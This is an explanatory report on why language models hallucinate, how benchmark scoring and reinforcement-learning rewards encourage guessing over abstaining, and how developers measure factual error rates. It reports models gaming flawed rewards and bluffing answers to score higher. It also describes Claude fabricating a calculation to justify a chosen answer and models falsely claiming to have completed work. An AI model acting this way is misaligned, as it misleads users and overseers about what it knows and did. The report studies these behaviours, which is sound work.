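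To find out what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the training data contained one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, roughly as "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta", rather than to the person's name. A question that gives only the name therefore supplies too little of that passage for the model to recall the employer. In models trained on varied biographies, the classifier identified the employer almost perfectly from the state right after the name.

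A rare fact has probably appeared in only one or two wordings, so this experiment may explain why Gemini 3 Pro could complete an obscure Wikipedia passage but not answer a question about it. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for the others. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Both results suggest that developers can make stored facts easier to reach by rewriting the training text.

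### Facts that work in one direction

Models can also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts put the description first, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training facts put the name first, the model could not supply the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Paraphrases did not help, because they all kept the original order. Including other facts in both orders did not help either.

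GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a parent in 79% of the questions about celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked about the parents it had named, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This may be because GPT-4 had learned to avoid discussing private individuals, but Llama-1 models without any such training had the same weakness.

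Models readily conclude that B is A when a prompt includes "A is B", so the reversal curse is not a failure of logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that rule out a failure to understand inverse relations, such as parent and child, and trace the problem to word order in training. When the training text gave facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. Most facts on the web are too rare to appear in both orders by chance. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), this is why the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens. The paper's remedy is to train on every text a second time with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved results on reversed questions.

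Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in the reverse direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse, and reasoning reduced the gap to about two percentage points. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the original ones. The models evidently store some link in both directions, but the reverse link is often too weak for them to produce a name that isn't already in front of them.

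### A signal for familiar names

A model that cannot recall a fact could still abstain if something inside it signaled that the fact was missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The team used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break each list down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns respond to something a person can name.

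"Do I Know This Entity?" sorted players, films, songs and cities by whether the model got at least two facts about them right or none at all, and left out the cases in between. One pattern of activity inside the model appeared almost only for known names, such as LeBron James or *12 Angry Men*, and another appeared for unknown ones, such as an invented player named Wilson Brown or a film named *20 Angry Men*. Both patterns were present before the model was trained to act as an assistant, so post-training seems to have linked an existing signal to declining to answer.

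The researchers then strengthened the "unknown" pattern by hand, which made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the pattern from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a person by attending to the name, and the "unknown" pattern reduced that attention.

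In a 2025 article on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reported a comparable mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation with a user, features that represent "can't answer the question" are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, and Claude answers. In one hallucination, a researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model could not recall any of the person's papers. The model then credited the researcher with a paper that other people had written. The titles that chatbots invented for Kalai's dissertation could have the same cause, but nobody has traced how the models produced them.

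A signal that a name is familiar does not reliably show whether the model can recall a particular fact about that person, and these studies explain only part of the behaviour. Strengthening the "known" pattern only slightly reduced how often Gemma declined to answer, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. Their best pattern could tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic chose to present cases where its method worked and reports many others where it did not. The mechanism is probably real, but this evidence does not show what share of a current chatbot's errors it causes.

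### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

Models make some errors even when they can recall every fact they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). Each question gave two names and a description that fitted both people, plus one fact that ruled one out. In a simplified example, the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because his name is so closely associated with relativity.

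Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The team also asked the models for the decisive fact about each scientist separately. With little reasoning, Claude chose wrongly on 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. In each of the eight settings, at most 5.5% of the errors came from questions where the model had got both facts wrong. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings.

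Missing knowledge still matters. Claude's error rate was 19% when it had both facts right and 40% when it did not. Most of Gemini's few errors came on questions where it had both facts right, which is unsurprising because those made up 97% of the questions. The models also had to pick one of two names, so the test provides little evidence about abstaining.

Hu and colleagues expected strong associations from training to pull models toward the wrong answer, and tested whether this meant favoring famous people. Every model instead made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The team suspects that narrower associations, between a person and a particular prize or institution, cause the errors, but could not confirm this without access to the models' internals or training text.

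### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Adding missing facts during post-training can make a model hallucinate more about other facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. Once it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. This is probably because learning a new fact this way also trains the model to answer confidently when it has nothing to recall.

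*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later studies, one of which found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its response resembles the answers that accompanied unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Pairing unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should therefore teach the model to abstain on others like them. Another study found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a name from the new material can appear where it does not belong. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. The biography experiments support this, because fine-tuning on questions worked well only when the model had stored the facts in a usable form during pretraining.

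### How one error leads to the next

In longer answers, a single failure of recall can produce several false claims. The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier words, and has no separate record of which of them were guesses. Training documents are mostly self-consistent, so a biography that places someone's doctorate at Harvard tends to name a Harvard adviser. When DeepSeek wrongly placed Kalai's dissertation at Harvard, the most natural continuation would therefore have been more false details that fitted Harvard.

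False claims cluster in some answers and are absent from others, partly because a claim is more likely to be wrong when it follows a wrong one. Suppose an answer makes two claims, and the first is wrong 10% of the time. The second is wrong 5% of the time after a correct first claim and 60% of the time after a wrong one. The second claim is then wrong in 10.5% of answers overall (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6), and more than half of those errors follow an error in the first.

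Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give indirect evidence for this kind of dependence. In one version of the data, a person's birth date always came before the birth city. The model's internal state predicted the city much better once the date had appeared, even though the two were unrelated. If such a model wrote a wrong date, that date would be a misleading clue to the city, but the experiment did not test this.

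A model can also work backwards from a conclusion. Anthropic's researchers traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a target answer and made up the value of an intermediate calculation so that its written steps would lead there. An explanation that agrees with an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Reasoning before settling on an answer avoids some of this. In the scientist test, more reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.15%. The model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, so an early mistake can cause errors in everything that follows.

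## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, and the experiments on Gemma and Claude found internal signals that could help it decide when to do so. Models often guess anyway, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to scoring. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is the best strategy.

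### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering scores q points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when q is tiny. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses scores about ten points more than one that abstains, but it also gives about 3,640 false birthdays.

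Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question where each response scores 0 or 1, abstentions score 0, and at least one other response scores 1. Even if the model has no idea which response is correct, at least one candidate must have some chance of being right, while an abstention has none. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's design. According to OpenAI's preprint, it also covers models with web search, which face the same choice whenever a search finds nothing useful.

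Reinforcement learning uses scores as rewards, so training can teach a model to guess. Developers also use benchmark results to choose between training data, methods and snapshots, and a snapshot that guesses more often will score higher on an accuracy test.

### What popular benchmarks give credit for

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring was on four prominent leaderboards. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests. The others, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each ranked models on a single test. The four leaderboards used ten benchmarks in total.

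| Benchmark | What earns points | Credit for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
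| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of these benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

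Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some test skills that have little to do with factual knowledge, such as writing software patches. The wider HELM collection also includes tests that give credit for abstaining. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. However, developers advertise their models with results from the benchmarks in the table, and those results mostly do not distinguish errors from abstentions.

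OpenAI's explainer shows how much this can hide by comparing two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it made nearly three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost just a twentieth of the credit given for a correct one, GPT-5-mini would score higher.

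Kalai and colleagues later reran both models and got similar results, with GPT-5-mini answering 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. They then added an instruction to make a best guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. About 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, but abstaining still lowered its accuracy score.

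### How confident should a model be before it answers?

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with a probability q of being right earns on average

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L.

This is above zero only if q is greater than t = L/(1 + L). For a chosen threshold t, the matching penalty is L = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if confidence exceeds (t) | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
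| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. This is a misprint, since the preprint's formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is also the figure in the *Nature* article. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and zero for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

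India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Students in those exams know the rules before they start, but AI tests with penalties have usually applied them without telling the model beforehand. For example, Anthropic's "net score" subtracts one point per error, so a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. A model that abstains unless it is 90% sure would score badly, even where that much caution is appropriate.

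Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. If the threshold is secret, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right. If the question states the threshold, one model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are serious. They call this ability "behavioral calibration", and it does not require the model to report a percentage. Testers can check it by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues want open rubrics added to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while so many other tests reward guessing.

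### The experiment with open rubrics

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. They kept the first answer if the model judged that the two agreed, and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know". Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the results. Their article calls OpenAI's model GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists it as GPT-5.2.

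Each cell below gives the average score per question without the remedy and then with it.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
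| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy cut the error rate (the first column minus the second) from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. But it also lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the remedy raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

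At a penalty of zero, the rubric told the models never to abstain, so the team changed the remedy and had each model choose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there came from the second attempt, not from abstaining. The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to favor the remedy even when the question did not mention the penalty. The case for penalizing errors is therefore stronger than the case for announcing the penalty, at least for this remedy.

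Telling the models the penalty changed their behaviour. Without the remedy, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule. In Kalai and colleagues' data, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the remedy scored below zero, worse than if it had answered "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, excluding abstentions.

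Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't specify a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that follows stated rubrics well may still misjudge how careful to be in ordinary use. Tests without a stated rubric are more realistic in this respect, and could measure whether a model recognizes without being told when a mistake would be serious.

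### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives one point for a correct final answer and zero for anything else, which creates the same incentive as an accuracy benchmark. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied its effects by measuring how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have, using more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

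Two models with extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved their accuracy. They often made up the missing information. However, both had learned to reason by imitating written examples, so these results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

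The Tülu 3 models provide a more direct test, because their developers released a snapshot after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers made the models abstain more on most kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reversed some of this improvement. Abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, however, dropped sharply during the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples for that stage included too few such questions.

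Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often expressed doubt before ending in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally detect when a problem cannot be solved but fail to say so. In *AbstentionBench*, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current chatbots.

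Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, four small models almost never abstained on unanswerable questions. One test problem described consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, gave the average after someone erased one, and asked which was missing. It left out the original problem's statement that the integers start at 1, so it had no unique answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

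The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for "I don't know" on those. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 81% of the time, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 79%, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4%. The training also carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens live, on which Qwen2.5-7B abstained 94% of the time instead of 1%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most five percentage points on four tests and by up to ten on a fifth, which had only 40 problems.

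This is good evidence that the training signal matters, but Shi and colleagues did not remove the incentive to guess on ordinary questions. If a problem had an answer that the model could not find, "I don't know" still scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. Their method teaches a model to notice faulty questions, but a question about someone's birthday is not faulty just because the model never learned the date.

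### Rewards that take confidence into account

The simplest alternative is to score errors below abstentions. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. This can go wrong early in training. Many developers use GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. When a model still gets most questions wrong, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, so GRPO strengthens the abstentions. According to *KARL* (2026), training with fixed rewards of this kind can lead a model to abstain on everything. All the responses in a group then score the same, and the model stops learning.

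Another approach has the model answer every question and also state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

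One might worry that a model could collect an easy reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them. The mathematics rules this out. If an answer has a true probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected score is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

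The logarithmic score, a common alternative confidence penalty, can break this. With it, an answer that has probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, earns an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5, this is −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models exploited rewards with this kind of flaw, mostly by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer. The problem did not appear with a logarithmic penalty scaled down enough to remove the advantage of being wrong.

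Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from which they had removed some of the supporting text. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with their new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, ordinary reinforcement learning raised calibration error from the original model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

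The model was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On those six sets, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Withholding low-confidence answers would therefore still let through many errors and block many correct answers.

*CalibraRL* (2026) extends the approach to models that read retrieved documents, and found that these models gave many wrong answers with stated confidence above 80%. Its reward penalizes confidence that does not match accuracy. It also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how well the model usually answers that question, to discourage "I don't know" when the model could have answered correctly.

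None of these methods lets a user choose how cautious the model should be. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt failed. The model hallucinated about equally often whatever the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose six of eight responses abstain, scoring 0, and two are wrong. The wrong ones score −1 if the penalty is 1 and −9 if it is 9, but the spread is also nine times larger with the higher penalty. After the division, a wrong answer therefore counts as −1.73 and an abstention as +0.58 in both cases. Most groups in training contained only one or two different scores, so the model received almost no information about the size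 of the penalty.

He and colleagues removed the division. To stop very large penalties from dominating the training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, without changing the best decision. The resulting model, based on Qwen3-4B, did respond to the prompt, and was the first single model to learn this kind of control. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% on average across eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% requested.

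### Is scoring the main cause?

These experiments are strong evidence that training rewards influence guessing. Models abstained less after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and abstained more when researchers changed the reward. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer wrong answers than a model with about the same knowledge, because it abstained more often.

But scoring does not explain where the false answers come from. As the birthday example showed, a pretrained model produces them before anyone has tested it, and OpenAI's explainer says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Scoring can at most explain why later training fails to remove them, and it may not fully explain that. The four models in the *Nature* experiment were told the penalty and still answered too often, and the model that Damani and colleagues trained with a well-designed reward was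 only moderately good at recognizing its own errors. Past rewards for guessing may have contributed to the *Nature* models' overconfidence, but part of the problem seems to be that models cannot reliably detect their own errors. The drop in abstention during Tülu 3's first stage suggests that gaps in the training examples matter too.

The role of public leaderboards is less certain than that of training rewards. The *Nature* experiment shows which remedies a given score would favor, but it did not test how developers choose between models or whether changing a leaderboard would reduce hallucinations. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a lower headline score does not always stop a company from choosing a more careful model. Developers also set their own training rewards and could penalize errors without waiting for benchmarks to change.

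It is unclear whether any of the ten surveyed benchmarks has changed its main score since June 2025. The *Nature* article from April 2026 still relied on the 2025 survey, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The clearer change is that other measures now appear alongside accuracy, such as the net scores Anthropic has published and the guess rates Artificial Analysis reports. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, 57%, but according to the website Live in the Future, its guess rate was nearly 90%.

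## How do developers test for factual errors, and how far have rates fallen?

Developers test models on short questions with known answers and on longer tasks like those people bring to chatbots. A model can improve much more on one kind of test than on the other. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, the share of claims that were wrong was about two-thirds lower for its reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3. On short factual questions, the reasoning version's error rate was 40%, compared with 46% for o3.

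### Short questions with one right answer

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy but very different error rates on SimpleQA, a test that is easy to grade because each question has one short answer. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5 without web access, so the results reflect what the models could recall. The two main versions of GPT-5 were gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

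| SimpleQA, no web access | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

The gpt-5-thinking model was one percentage point more accurate than o3 and abstained on about 5% more of the questions, so its lower error rate came mostly from abstaining. It still guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it could not answer correctly.

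Google has since produced a revised version called SimpleQA Verified. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of the revised test's questions correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 55% because the questions differ from the original set. Anthropic also tested the model on ECLeKTic, which it extended to 12 languages. Google built that test from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when it collected them. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared, partly because it tended to respond that it was unsure.

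### Long answers, checked claim by claim

To test GPT-5's longer answers, OpenAI took prompts from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The grading had three steps:

1. One copy of o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the prompt.
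2. OpenAI divided the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another copy of o3, together with the prompt and the full answer.
3. That copy looked the claims up on the web and marked each one true, false or unsure.

The rates below come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Claim error rate | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
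| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, no search | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3, with search | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, no search | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, with search | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Public prompts may not resemble what people ask, so OpenAI also used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search switched on. Another model with web access checked the responses for major and minor errors. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

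On these prompts, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The share of responses with a major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. A model can lower this share by saying less, but gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response as o3 (7.2 compared with 7.7, according to OpenAI's chart), so brevity explains little of the improvement. For gpt-5-main, the share of responses with a major error was 11.6%, down from GPT-4o's 20.6%. Brevity may explain slightly more of that improvement, because gpt-5-main made 5.9 correct claims per response compared with GPT-4o's 6.8.

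### Conversations that went wrong before

OpenAI's more recent cards use conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing a factual error. The company removes identifying details and has the new model respond. It then measures how often the response contains any error, and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI warns that it expects these rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations are especially prone to errors. Comparisons with earlier OpenAI models also favor newer ones, because the conversations were selected from those in which earlier models failed.

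OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes simulating a release to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use. The company took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and replaced the last response in each with one from the unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model then labelled the new responses. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and falsely claimed to have completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI considered the overall rate of fabricated facts very low, but said its labelling model was less precise for that category.

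OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with its real conversations. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 30 in 100,000 might appear as 20 or 45. Comparing two simulations removes some of this error. However, OpenAI tested several categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, and each test had a one in ten chance of finding a significant change where there was none. The 10% fall could therefore be noise.

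### Tests built with doctors and lawyers

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades each response against a rubric that physicians wrote. HealthBench Professional does the same for tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Longer responses meet more of the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on the professional version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

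The adjusted professional score fell from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 39.6 for GPT-5.1, then rose to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for Astra. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and Astra 58.3, and OpenAI thinks this version is close to the limit of what it can measure. The rubrics reward completeness and good judgment as well as accuracy, so a higher score on either test doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements.

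A legal test run by Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has stricter rules on false statements. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges compare each finished document with the source files, and a document with one material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis's medical-records test, MLCR-AA, likewise requires a complete answer with no claim that contradicts the record.

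OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). A percentage reduction does not show how many false claims remain, because a fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% would both be reductions of 52.5%.

### From test results to a finished product

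Testing reduces errors only if developers act on the results. OpenAI found that earlier reasoning models made up information when a search tool failed or when a user asked about an image that was not there. For GPT-5, it built training tasks with broken tools and missing inputs, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not finish. Developers can also use scores directly as rewards, as OpenAI did when it rated responses for flattery on conversations resembling ChatGPT traffic.

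Developers have also changed the product around the model. At GPT-5's release, a router in ChatGPT sent each request to either the fast or the reasoning version, and OpenAI kept training that router on signals that included measured correctness. The fast version, gpt-5-main, had a claim error rate of 9.6%, more than twice that of the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking. Search was not always on, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to search well and to make fewer errors when answering from memory.

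Developers also have to choose which snapshot and configuration of a model to test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, says that the snapshot, reasoning time and grading setup are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. The published score may also come from a better configuration than the one a user gets. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's highest score across all effort settings, which control how much it reasons.

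Factual errors seem to have less formal weight in release decisions than dangerous capabilities do. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for biology and cybersecurity that trigger extra safeguards. The hallucination sections of its system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra compare each model with earlier ones but set no maximum error rate.

### OpenAI's figures from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

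Each row below compares two models on the same test.

| Release | Models | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Prompts like ChatGPT traffic | False claims: 4.5% and 12.7%. Responses with a major error: 4.8% and 22.0% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | Prompts like ChatGPT traffic | False claims: 9.6% and 12.9%. Responses with a major error: 11.6% and 20.6% |
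| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking | Prompts like ChatGPT traffic | False claims: 0.8% and 1.1%. Responses with a major error: 5.8% and 7.3% |
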